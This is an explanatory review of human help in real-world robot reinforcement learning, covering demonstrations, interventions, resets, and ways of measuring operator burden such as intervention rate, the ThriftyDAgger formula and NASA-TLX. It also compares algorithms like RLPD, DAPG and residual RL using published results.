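# Human supervision in real-world robot learning: demonstrations, posed examples, interventions and the burden on the operator

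## Why a robot learning by trial and error needs human help

Robot manipulation is the use of mechanical arms, grippers and hands to grasp, move and assemble objects. Engineers long programmed such robots by hand. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces those methods from the late twentieth century through the 2010s and describes the later turn to robots that learn. Some robots learn by imitation, copying recorded human actions. Others use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the robot tries an action, receives a score, and gradually favours actions that scored well. A robot trained by RL can outperform its teacher, but on a real machine trial and error is slow, sometimes causes damage, and often fails unless a person helps.

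### The learning problem, with a memory card

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a system they call HIL-SERL to teach a real robot arm to push a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. The arm starts with the card in its gripper and must line it up with narrow openings at both ends of the slot, then press down. Slightly too much force tilts the card in the gripper, and too little leaves it only partly inserted.

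Ten times a second, the robot reads its *state*, which consists of images from two wrist cameras, the position and velocity of the gripper, and the forces on it. It then takes an *action*, here a small commanded movement and rotation. The *policy* is the learned rule, here a neural network, that turns the state into the action. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends in success or in a time-out after 100 steps, about ten seconds. The *reward* is a number the robot receives at each step. Luo and colleagues gave a positive reward, treated here as 1, when the card was fully in and zero otherwise. Between episodes, a *reset* puts the arm and card back in a starting arrangement.

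The policy should maximise the *discounted return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Luo and colleagues set γ to 0.97. With a single reward of 1 at the end, inserting a card in 83 steps gives a return of about 0.08 and inserting it in 48 steps gives about 0.23, so maximising the return favours faster insertion. These step counts correspond to measured times. Their RL policy took 4.8 seconds per insertion, while a policy trained by imitation on a comparable amount of human data took 8.3 seconds.

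An early movement may matter a great deal even though the reward comes seconds later. To handle this delay, the algorithm trains a second network, the *critic* Q(s, a), to predict the discounted return after action a in state s. For each recorded step, it moves Q(s, a) slightly towards the target r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would take there. The step that seats the card has a target of 1. Once the critic has learned that, the step before has a target of 0.97 and the one before that 0.94, so value spreads backwards from the success. The policy shifts towards actions with high predicted value but keeps some randomness so that it keeps exploring.

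For all of this to work, the recorded data must include at least one success. Otherwise, every target is zero and the critic has no reward to propagate to earlier steps.

### The exploration problem

A reward that arrives only on success is called *sparse*. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that sparse rewards are the natural choice for many robot tasks, since a grasp, for example, either holds or it doesn't. They compare the search for such a reward to looking for a needle in a haystack. Some researchers add a small penalty for time. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 at every other step. The penalty encourages a robot that already succeeds occasionally to work faster, but it doesn't guide a robot that has yet to succeed. Leaving discounting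 aside, every failed episode of 100 steps totals −5, whether the card stopped a millimetre from the slot or on the far side of the table.

An engineer can instead reward the robot for getting closer to the goal. Ibarz and colleagues have used these *shaped* rewards successfully, but calculating them requires the objects' positions, which are hard to determine from camera images alone. Shaped rewards can also penalize a necessary detour, such as backing away from a door handle to approach it from another angle.

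A robot that searches at random can take years to succeed even once. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, each from five options, and the robot guesses. Its chance of success on each attempt is (1/5)¹⁰, or one in 9,765,625. At ten seconds an attempt, with no time allowed for resets, the average wait for the first success is about three years. An eleventh choice would raise it to about fifteen. If the robot instead found out after each choice whether it was right, it would need an average of five guesses per choice, or fifty attempts in all, and would finish in under ten minutes.

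Theorists call this kind of problem a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a version in which a learner that does not adapt its exploration needs on the order of 2ᴴ episodes, where H is the number of steps. Strategies that seek out whatever the learner is most unsure about avoid this exponential growth. But Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues note in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that these strategies have to quantify uncertainty, which is difficult for neural networks that work from images.

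Inserting a card is in one way easier than opening a lock, because many slightly different motions succeed and a later step can correct an earlier one. But an attempt can take up to a hundred steps, and each action is a continuous movement in six dimensions. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated arm that had to lift a block to a point in the air. A strong RL method of the time failed completely, because random motion almost never closed the gripper on the block. Earlier researchers had started half of the practice attempts with the block already in the gripper, which made the same task the easiest of the three tested.

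Uchendu and colleagues generalise that trick. An existing policy, the guide, carries the robot most of the way, and the learner practises only the end. As the learner improves, the guide hands over progressively earlier. In the ten-choice task, the robot first starts nine choices in and needs five guesses on average to find the last one. It then starts eight choices in, and so on back to the beginning, which takes about fifty attempts in total. They prove that such a guide can reduce the number of samples needed from exponential in the length of the task to polynomial. The guide can choose poor actions as long as it reaches the states that a good policy would pass through. Much human help works in the same way, and without human data, Luo and colleagues' robot never succeeded.

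### What practice costs on a real machine

Simulators run far faster than real time and can run many copies at once, so a long search matters less in simulation. However, policies trained there often fail on hardware because simulated physics and images differ from the real ones. Training on the real robot avoids this mismatch but loses the speed. The memory-card task took 32,000 steps, or 53 minutes of motion, in a session that lasted an hour and a half including resets, pauses and computation. That was quick compared with the two to four hours that Ibarz and colleagues gave a few years earlier for simple tasks such as opening a door or stacking Lego blocks.

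Random, jerky exploration can also damage motors and gearboxes, and wear changes the task while the robot is still learning it. Ibarz and colleagues saw one grasping policy lose 5% of its performance within 800 grasps as the robot's fingers degraded. The walking robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually made holes in its own feet. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes a robot that swung its base into a cabinet, another that drove its elbow into a camera, and a wrist that overloaded when a robot lifted a bucket from a squat. The operator advised standing up before lifting. Damage can also spoil data. In *Models Matter* (2026), a study of tasks with heavy physical contact, the experimenters inspected parts before and after every run. If they found damage, they discarded and repeated every trial since the part last passed inspection.

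Someone also has to restore the scene between attempts. Luo and colleagues counted the memory card as inserted before the slot's lock engaged, so that a scripted motion could reset the task. When the task was to press a loose USB cable into a clip, a person reset it by hand. *CRONOS* (2026), a benchmark for robot learning without regular resets, shows objects drifting apart until they leave the robot's reach. No attempt can then earn any reward until a person steps in.

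Resets also affect how well a robot learns. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated three-fingered hand to reposition an object. When the algorithm received the object's exact position and the true reward, it needed about 200,000 samples with resets and 500,000 without. When it worked from images, it needed 800,000 with resets and never reached the same standard without them. Even where training scores looked good, the finished policy did poorly from new starting points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a robot without resets staying near the goal and getting little practice from anywhere else.

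*Practice Is Not Free* (Telrandhe and Sharma, 2026) reports the same fragility in a cheap real arm left to practise with two previously trained policies. One policy put a cube in a tray and the other took it out, so each reset the scene for the other. In the first ten-minute session, the arm made eleven attempts, succeeded six times and needed a person once. Failed attempts took up 242 of the 434 seconds of execution. In an earlier trial, the policy for placing the cube worked on its own but failed five times out of five in the loop, because each attempt began wherever the arm had last stopped. Adding a five-second return to a home position fixed this.

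For all these reasons, most of the experiments that Ibarz and colleagues reviewed in 2021 had one operator closely watching one robot, ready to reset the scene or stop an unsafe movement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a robot that needs fewer manual resets may still depend on a specially prepared workspace, a backup controller or an expert's corrections.

### Three forms of help and two alternatives

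An operator can supply what blind search lacks in three ways:

- With a **demonstration**, the operator records the whole task, for instance by steering the arm with a 3D mouse, and so shows the robot how to do it.
- With a **posed example**, the operator sets up a state by hand, typically the card already in its slot, and so shows what "done" looks like. The robot has to find the motion itself.
- With an **intervention**, the operator watches the robot practise, takes control when it goes wrong and then hands control back. This shows what to do instead, in a situation that the robot got itself into.

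In the ten-choice task, a demonstration shows the robot one complete correct sequence. A posed example lets the robot recognise the open lock when it sees it. An intervention corrects the fourth choice when the robot has got three right and is stuck. In *Bootstrapping Intrinsically Motivated Learning with Human Demonstration*, Nguyen, Baranes and Oudeyer (2011) similarly distinguished between a teacher showing the means, the goal, both together, or a new situation to practise in. They favoured showing means and goal together, which is what a demonstration does. They also warned that a robot too dependent on its teacher would put people off teaching it.

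Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, copies demonstrations by training the policy to predict the operator's action in each recorded state. Its weakness is *compounding error*, in which a small mistake takes the robot into a state that no demonstration covered, where it makes a bigger one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the standard bound: a policy that errs with probability ε per step loses at most about εH² in reward over H steps. At one error per thousand steps, that is up to 10 steps' worth of reward in a 100-step task and up to 40 in a 200-step one. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that corrections during practice can reduce this growth from quadratic to linear. However, the 2020 paper also proves that in the worst case an expert on call brings no improvement over plain cloning, as one would expect where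 a single mistake can't be undone. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) also cautions that experiments favouring live correction rarely isolate the effect of the training loss, so part of the benefit may come from something else. RL addresses compounding error differently, by having the robot practise in the states that its own mistakes lead to.

Two alternatives avoid the search. In full teleoperation, a person controls every movement. The robot can do the job immediately if the operator can, but it needs the operator for as long as it works. In step-by-step instruction, a person or a program selects each step, such as moving above the slot, aligning the card or pressing. This sets the order of the steps, but the robot must already be able to carry out each one, and pressing with the right force is the hard part of the memory-card task. The approaches can also be combined, as when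 Luo and colleagues assembled a motherboard by chaining four learned skills with scripted motions in between.

### The trade-off

More guidance shortens the robot's search but demands more of the operator. For the memory card, the operator recorded 20 demonstrations of about ten seconds each, a little over three minutes of motion compared with years of guessing. Supervising the training that followed took much longer. For ninety minutes, the operator corrected the robot, often at first and less as it improved. On longer jobs, the need for constant attention itself limits training. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fatigue, delay and cost restrict how long and how widely anyone can train robots this way.

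According to *E2HiL* (2026), methods that do without resets or explore autonomously save human effort but often lengthen training considerably, which is why few people have adopted them for real robots. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) improved this trade-off in *UniIntervene* with a model that makes most of the corrections itself. Compared with leading methods that rely on a human supervisor, it cut human interventions by 57% and raised average success by 8.6%.

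The amount a robot learns from an hour of human attention also varies. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot, the participants tended to step in once progress had stalled, and the actions they then took were further from optimal than those in human demonstrations. Telrandhe and Sharma propose a scheduler that would score each practice attempt by the skill gained minus a weighted sum of robot time, joint movement and human interruptions. The operator sets the weights, and someone supervising several robots at once might well give one interruption more weight than many minutes of robot time.

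## How the burden on the operator is measured

A count of interruptions, like the one in Telrandhe and Sharma's scheduler, gives the same weight to a two-second nudge and a ten-minute rescue. Researchers have devised finer measures, some calculated from the robot's logs and others from questionnaires. Each leaves out part of the operator's work, so different measures can rank the same two systems differently.

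### Handovers and hands-on time

One approach treats burden as time lost. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) pointed out that an operator who helps a robot must first drop other work, take hold of the controls and understand the situation. They compared ten interventions of two actions each with two of ten actions. The operator performs twenty actions either way, but the first pattern involves five times as many handovers.

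Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, put this into a formula:

B = C × (L + I)

B is the expected burden per episode. C is the number of context switches, meaning handovers from the robot to the operator. L is the delay each switch causes, including the delay when the operator hands control back. I is the number of actions the operator takes per intervention. Burden is measured in time steps, with one action per step.

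Suppose L, the number of steps added for each takeover, is 10. If an operator takes over four times for 15 actions each, the burden is 4 × (10 + 15) = 100 steps. If an operator takes over once for 60 actions, it is 1 × (10 + 60) = 70 steps. Both operators control the robot for 60 steps, so the 30-step difference comes entirely from the three extra takeovers.

A delay of 10 steps is one second at ten actions a second, the rate in the memory-card task. That suits an operator who is already watching with a hand on the 3D mouse. If the operator is busy across the room and needs 30 seconds to reach the robot and understand the problem, L is 300. The four short interventions then take 1,260 steps, or just over two minutes, and the single long one takes 36 seconds. Only six seconds of each total is spent on correction.

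Fewer but longer interventions may require more correction in total, so whether they save time depends on the delay L. If the single intervention took 90 actions instead of 60, the two patterns would take the same total time at L = 10, and the single intervention would take less time at any longer delay. Hoque and colleagues report this break-even delay for each comparison in the *LazyDAgger* experiments, so readers can judge whether the result applies to their own workplace.

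The formula gives every handover the same delay, although interruptions are more disruptive at some moments than others. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment in which a computer interrupted people in the middle of a task or at a natural break. Mid-task interruptions made people slower, more anxious and more prone to errors.

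A low burden per episode can also mean a high burden overall if training takes longer. For example, a burden of 70 steps per episode over 400 episodes would total 28,000 steps, while a burden of 100 over 200 episodes would total 20,000. Long interventions score better under the formula, but Luo and colleagues advise against persistently using long ones that carry the robot to success. These make the critic overestimate the value of the robot's actions, especially early on, and can destabilise training. In their experience, the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

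The formula's largest omission is the work of watching the robot, which the operator must do continuously under human-gated supervision to decide when to step in. Because the operator is already paying attention, L is close to zero and the calculated burden is low, even though Hoque and colleagues themselves call this continuous monitoring a significant burden. Their formula suits robot-gated systems, in which the operator can do something else until the robot requests help.

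### Intervention rate

HIL-SERL and several later systems report an intervention rate instead. Luo and colleagues divide the steps under human control in each episode by the episode's total steps, then average over 20 episodes. *ReF-HIL* (2026) also uses the average share per episode. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), the successor to UniIntervene, Deng and colleagues calculate the share across all training steps.

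These two calculations can give different answers. Suppose the operator controls all of a 20-step episode, and the robot then completes a 100-step episode alone. The average of the two episodes' rates is 50%, but the operator controlled only 20 of the 120 steps, or 17%.

When a system automates some corrections, the rates of human and machine help also need to be reported separately. In *UniIntervene++*, some form of intervention was under way for an average of 56.04% of training steps, but a person was in control for only 0.77%. When the robot learned to insert a USB plug, the human rate was 0.96% over 18,000 steps, or about 17 seconds of human control in 29 minutes of training. The operator still couldn't leave, because someone had to be available to override the robot if it did something unsafe.

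The intervention rate excludes work done outside the episodes. Before training starts, Luo and colleagues typically collect 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure for the reward classifier, the network that detects whether the task is done. This takes about five minutes, or longer if the classifier makes mistakes that require more examples. They then record 20 to 30 demonstrations. For their USB task, the operator also reset the scene by hand during a two-and-a-half-hour session. When they taught a robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, they gave 30 demonstrations and no live corrections, so the intervention rate was zero by design, regardless of how much work it took to rebuild the tower.

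The rate also does not distinguish many short interventions from one long one. In a 100-step episode, four interventions of 15 actions and one of 60 both give a rate of 60%. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by reporting three figures for robots that learn household tasks by imitating corrections. Over four rounds of training, the number of takeovers per episode fell by 63.4%, the share of time under human control by 69.5%, and the total duration of takeovers per episode by 72.0%. Total duration fell more than the number of takeovers, so the average takeover must also have become somewhat shorter. The operators still supervised throughout, and *I3L* does not yet measure their total time.

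In the same experiments, the rate depended on who was supervising. Three people with different amounts of teleoperation experience each taught a robot arm to hang up a mug. In the first round, two of them controlled the arm about 16% of the time and the third 34.6%. All three figures fell with training, but the third person's final cumulative figure, 19.9%, was still higher than the other two people's first-round figures. The operator's patience, as well as the robot's ability, may therefore contribute to a low rate.

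### Return on human effort

When a few people look after many robots, what matters is how much the whole fleet achieves for the human time it uses. Hoque, Chen and colleagues, in *Fleet-DAgger*, a conference paper from 2022, proposed a measure called *return on human effort*:

ROHE = expected value of (M / N) × (total reward) / (1 + total human time)

M is the number of people and N is the number of robots. Total reward is summed over all robots for the whole period. Total human time increases by one for each step a person spends helping a robot, and the 1 added to it prevents division by zero when nobody helps. Apart from that 1, the measure is the average reward per robot divided by the average helping time per person.

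Suppose two people supervise four robots and spend 599 steps helping them. The robots complete 30 tasks, each worth a reward of 1, so the return is (2/4) × 30/600 = 0.025. If a better way of assigning people to robots reduced the help needed for the same 30 tasks to 299 steps, the return would double to 0.05.

Unlike the intervention rate, this measure includes manual resets. Putting a fallen robot back on its feet takes a set number of steps, all of which count as human time. But the measure leaves out handover delays and the time a person spends on call without helping.

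Because it is a ratio, it can also be high when the robots do very little. If the same four robots completed a single task with no help, their return would be (2/4) × 1/1 = 0.5, twenty times that of the fleet that completed 30 tasks. Hoque and colleagues therefore also report the number of completed tasks, the number of manual resets and the time robots spend idle waiting for a reset.

### What operators report

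Two operators can spend the same time at the controls but find the work very different in difficulty. To measure this, most teleoperation researchers use a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Breaking Down the Barriers* (Audonnet, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Sandra Hart's work at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1988. After a task, people rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number means a heavier workload on all six scales.

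In the original version, people also compare the scales in pairs to show which contributed most to their workload, and the overall score weights the scales accordingly. The "raw" version skips this step and takes a plain average. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, note that the raw version is quicker and its scores correlate closely with the weighted ones.

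In a typical example, *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), ten people drilled with a construction robot, both by teleoperation and in a semi-automatic mode. For teleoperation, the average ratings out of 100 were 67.5 for mental demand, 52.5 for physical demand, 62.5 for time pressure, 57.5 for performance, 70 for effort and 60 for frustration. The six ratings average 61.7, compared with 32.9 for the semi-automatic mode.

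Ten people are enough to show a difference of that size because their overall scores were fairly close together, with a standard deviation of 8 for teleoperation. Scores often vary more, as in *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), where joystick control averaged 32.54 with a standard deviation of 17.70. With that spread, the average of ten people's scores would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. Having the same people try both systems helps, but a small study can still easily miss a moderate difference.

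Audonnet and colleagues found that earlier studies of sharing control between person and robot typically had only 8 to 23 participants. In their own study of 74 people, frustration was the only scale on which participants used the full range of answers for every robot. They concluded that people's tolerance for frustration varies so much that frustration ratings may be a poor way to judge a system.

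Testing many scales in a small group can also produce false positives. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), a study of long-distance teleoperation, mental demand rose by about 15% between two sessions (p = 0.037), but no other scale changed significantly. The researchers suggest that long sessions may need breaks. Testing six independent scales at the usual 5% threshold gives a 26% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has, so this result is only weak evidence of fatigue.

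Comparing scores between papers is even harder. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) cautions that small differences between separately run studies don't show that one system takes less work. Some researchers use a scale of 0 to 100 and others use 1 to 7. The overall average can also hide opposite changes in mental and physical effort, as in *DexDirect* (2026), where guiding the arm by hand reduced mental effort but increased physical effort.

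The standard questions don't cover monitoring or interruptions separately. *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of people teaching household robots about their belongings, added questions on both, and on the effort of recalling the context. The answers on recalling context didn't agree well enough with one another to form a single score, so the study analysed them separately.

Operators may also dislike a burden that logs barely record. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) asked 15 people to teach a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. With one system, each person gave five demonstrations by steering the arm from a keyboard. With the other, called DemPref, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 comparison questions by choosing the better of two movements the robot proposed.

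DemPref replaced four demonstrations with 15 questions, but participants did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled with the keyboard. Several complained about the wait, because the computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than eleven minutes in total. One also found it hard to understand the purpose of the questions. With only 15 participants, the result doesn't prove that the two systems were equally easy. Participants still significantly preferred DemPref for future use and judged that the robot it trained did the task better. People evidently accept some inconvenience for a better robot, so studies need to ask about ease and preference separately.

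### The cost of watching

People find it demanding to monitor a robot, even when it needs no help. Said and colleagues point out that doctors and nurses in operating theatres and intensive care must constantly reassess the situation to stay aware of it, which takes substantial mental effort.

People also detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch, an effect known as the *vigilance decrement*, which Mackworth showed in studies of radar operators in the 1940s and 1950s. According to *Underload on the Road*, most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. Teaching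 the robot to insert the memory card took an hour and a half, and some tasks take much longer.

The decline is more likely when the events to catch are rare and the task demands little. Both conditions become more common as training progresses, because a better policy makes fewer mistakes and leaves the operator less to do. The intervention rate may therefore approach zero just as watching becomes hardest. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how people who passively supervise reliable automation can lose track of what it is doing and, when it fails, have trouble understanding why and choosing a response. L in the burden formula then grows even though the operator has been present throughout.

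Boredom is only one possible cause. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* lists both under-stimulating tasks and sustained high workload among the explanations researchers have studied. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* identifies little physical activity combined with constant attention as a reliable cause of missed signals.

This evidence comes from medicine, radar, aviation and driving, and robot training may differ. An operator who resets the scene by hand every few seconds has more to do than someone watching a radar screen, and the extra activity might help them stay attentive. If so, automating the resets would save effort but make the remaining work more monotonous.

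One way to measure the burden of watching a robot is to give the operator a second task. The lunar-arm study calculated a *dual-task cost*, the percentage by which people took longer to complete the main task when they also had to monitor something else. If a task takes 60 seconds alone and 75 seconds with monitoring, the dual-task cost is 25%. In robot training, the main task would be the operator's other work, and they would monitor the robot while doing it. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which people supervised a robot while sorting objects into categories. They found it hard to divide their attention and said that alerts from the robot reduced the need to keep checking on it.

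### What a full account would report

To give the whole burden of teaching a robot, researchers would need to report:

- the time spent before training on demonstrations, example images and labels, including any that had to be redone;
- the number of interventions, their length and the delay at each handover, added up over the whole of training;
- the number of manual resets and repairs, and how long they took;
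- the hours during which someone had to watch or stay on call, with the longest stretch without a break;
- how much other work the operator could do in that time, and how much it suffered;
- time spent waiting for the robot or computer;
- scores on all six NASA-TLX scales, with the range used, the number of people and the spread of their answers;
- how many operators took part, how experienced they were and how much their results differed;
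- how often the finished policy succeeds without help, since a session can also be short because the robot or the person failed early.

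## Demonstrations as a starting point

A demonstration gives a robot a success that random search might take years to find. Researchers disagree about how the robot should then use it. Some first train a policy to copy the demonstration and then improve the policy through practice. Others treat the demonstration as ordinary experience, as though the robot had happened to succeed by itself. Luo and colleagues took the second approach with the memory card, using RLPD ("reinforcement learning with prior data"), an algorithm from *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith and colleagues, 2023).

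### Two buffers

RLPD keeps two buffers, or stores of recorded steps: one for demonstrations and one for practice. Each entry holds a state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. With the demonstrations loaded, training repeats this cycle:

1. The robot takes one action with its current policy and adds the step to the practice buffer.
2. The computer draws a batch of N steps at random, half from each buffer.
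3. For each step in the batch, it calculates a target, y = r + γ min Q′(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, which stops the target from shifting too fast. RLPD trains several critics (ten by default) and takes the lowest estimate from one or two of them, picked at random.
4. It adjusts every critic to reduce the average squared error, L = (1/N) Σ (y − Q(s, a))².
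5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, it adjusts the policy once, to raise the average of Q(s, ã) − α log π(ã | s) over the batch. Here ã is an action that the policy itself picks in state s, and Q is the average of the critics. The second term rewards randomness, and α sets how strongly.

Drawing half of each batch from the demonstrations matters more as the amount of practice data grows. For the memory card, 20 demonstrations of about ten seconds each provided roughly 2,000 steps, and practice eventually added 32,000. In a single buffer, demonstrations would have fallen to 6% of each batch. With two buffers they stay at 50%, so by the end the computer draws each demonstrated step 16 times as often as each practised one.

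Ball and colleagues compared separate buffers with a shared one on simulated robot hands. Separate buffers helped the robot find successes in a pen-turning task. In a door-opening task, the robot found them equally well with a shared buffer, but results varied more from run to run. The exact share of data drawn from each buffer made little difference, though half was the best compromise between speed and stability. RLPD still needs practice data because it is not designed to learn from recordings alone.

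The repeated rounds in step 5 spread value back from the end of a demonstration without waiting for the robot to move. *SERL* (2024), a software suite that preceded HIL-SERL, lists these rounds as one of three changes that make RLPD suitable for real robots. The others are the half-and-half batches and *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the critic.

The operator demonstrates only one action in each state, so the critic has to estimate the value of all the others. If an estimate is too high, the policy moves towards that action, the error enters the next round of targets, and the estimates can grow without limit. Layer normalisation limits this growth because it prevents any estimate from exceeding the size of the weights in the critic's last layer, however unfamiliar the action. When Ball and colleagues cut the data for three simulated hand tasks from 500 recordings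 to the 22 made by people, RLPD still beat earlier methods, but without layer normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

### How the policy can surpass its teacher

The policy update uses the states that the operator passed through, but it scores the policy's own choice of action in them, not the operator's. Because of discounting, an action that leads to success sooner scores higher than the operator's, and the policy shifts towards it once the robot discovers it. An imitation learner would keep copying the operator's slower action, along with any hesitation in the recording.

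Demonstrations still shape where the robot explores. Luo and colleagues mapped the gripper's positions as the robot learned to insert the memory card. The positions gradually formed a funnel, wide at the varied starting points and narrow at the slot, centred on the demonstrated paths. Within the funnel, the robot had learned to get back on course from positions that no demonstration had covered.

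This freedom also lets the policy abandon parts of the demonstrated method that matter. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, taught a robot to fit a lid into a vent by inserting one edge and then the other. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through the opening instead, which could damage the parts. It scored 84% when only edge-first insertions counted and 100% when any insertion counted. A reward that checks only whether the lid is in doesn't distinguish between the two methods. The demonstrations showed the lid going in edge first, but RLPD doesn't require the policy to do the same.

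### Methods that stay close to the demonstrations

DAPG, or demonstration augmented policy gradient, keeps pulling the policy towards the operator's actions. Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, first trained a policy by behaviour cloning and then improved it with the update

g = Σ ∇log π(a | s) A(s, a) + Σ ∇log π(a | s) w

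The first sum covers practice and the second covers demonstrations. ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes action a more likely in state s. A is the *advantage*, or how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. The weight w on the demonstrated actions is 0.1 × 0.95ᵏ times the largest advantage in the current practice data, where k is the number of training rounds so far. By round 50, the factor 0.95ᵏ has fallen to about 8% of its starting value, so the demonstrations influence training strongly at first and less later.

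Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the second sum because cloning alone left part of the recordings unused. Their cloned policy could often pick up a hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The robot could use what the demonstrations showed about hitting the nail only after practice had made its grasp reliable.

In simulation, a robot hand trained using DAPG, with 25 demonstrations and a sparse reward, learned to move a ball in under 6 hours and to open a door in under 5. RL with a carefully shaped reward and no demonstrations took 98 hours and 16 hours. With a sparse reward and no demonstrations, the hand never learned three of the four tasks. *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) later showed that DAPG also speeds up learning on real hardware.

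*Residual RL* keeps a fixed controller and learns a correction to add to it:

action = base action + learned correction

*Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) used a base controller that engineers had designed by hand. *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) replaced it with a policy cloned from demonstrations, so that engineers didn't have to design one. The robot then starts with roughly the right behaviour and only has to correct the remaining errors. If the base policy is badly wrong, though, the robot starts practising with poor behaviour.

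Luo and colleagues tested residual RL and DAPG with 200 demonstrations per task. Residual RL flipped an object in a pan in 97% of trials but never inserted the memory card. DAPG succeeded in 72% of trials at flipping the object and 8% at inserting the card. HIL-SERL succeeded in 100% of trials on both tasks with far fewer demonstrations. Luo and colleagues explain that cloned policies are poor at precise work, so methods that rely heavily on them are too.

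The comparison overstates the benefit of RLPD, because HIL-SERL also had live corrections. Without corrections and with the same 200 demonstrations, RLPD averaged 49% over three tasks, against 33% for DAPG and 32% for residual RL. IBRL, which combines a cloned policy with an RL policy, averaged 57%. RLPD's way of using demonstrations therefore accounts for only part of HIL-SERL's lead.

On longer tasks, staying close to the cloned policy can be an advantage. Iavorskaia and colleagues combined residual RL with live corrections from an operator. They set the learned correction to zero at the start, so the robot began exactly as the cloned policy would, and penalised large corrections. They also trained the learned correction to match the difference between the operator's action and the cloned policy's. Without this imitation term, success on an easy peg-insertion task fell from 100% to 20%.

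With 20 demonstrations and 45 minutes of training, a robot using a residual policy learned to route a cable round a post and plug it in. It succeeded in 88% of trials with two cameras and 100% with three, while HIL-SERL never succeeded. Luo and colleagues usually trained HIL-SERL for one to two and a half hours, so it might have succeeded with more time. HIL-SERL was faster on every task it did learn. It fitted the vent lid in 2.0 seconds, compared with 6.0 for the residual policy, which kept more of the operator's careful pace.

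Current systems often combine the approaches. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the same 15 to 30 demonstrations both train a fixed cloned policy and fill the replay buffer.

### What a demonstration costs, by device

The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes several ways to record a demonstration. The most direct is hand guidance, or kinesthetic teaching, in which the operator physically moves the robot's arm through the task. The operator can also move a leader arm, a replica that can be cheaply 3D-printed, and the robot follows. More portable options include virtual-reality (VR) controllers, smartphones, 3D mice and joysticks.

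In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people taught a robot three tasks by hand guidance, joystick and hand gestures. The robot then replayed each recording, usually at least three times. The last column below shows the length of a demonstration divided by the replay success rate, a rough measure of teaching time per usable demonstration.

| Task | Device | Length of demonstration | Successful replays | Time per usable demonstration |
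|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | Hand guidance | 17 s | 88% | 20 s |
| | Joystick | 26 s | 99% | 26 s |
| | Gestures | 38 s | 93% | 41 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | Hand guidance | 20 s | 83% | 23 s |
| | Joystick | 39 s | 80% | 49 s |
| | Gestures | 42 s | 72% | 58 s |
| Wrap a cable | Hand guidance | 24 s | 58% | 41 s |
| | Joystick | 65 s | 53% | 123 s |
| | Gestures | 75 s | 49% | 153 s |

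The joystick was the most reliable device for picking up the peg, which mostly meant moving straight down. But each device's score on that task comes from only 16 demonstrations, so the gap between 88% and 99% amounts to about two bad recordings. Hand guidance still took less time per usable demonstration on the peg task. Its lead was largest on the cable task, where the gripper has to move and turn continuously and joystick users had to break the motion into separate commands.

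People rated the mental demand of hand guidance at 1.71 and of the joystick at 3.86 on a scale of 1 to 7. The joystick was less physically demanding than hand guidance or gestures. All eight people found hand guidance the easiest, though two preferred gestures overall.

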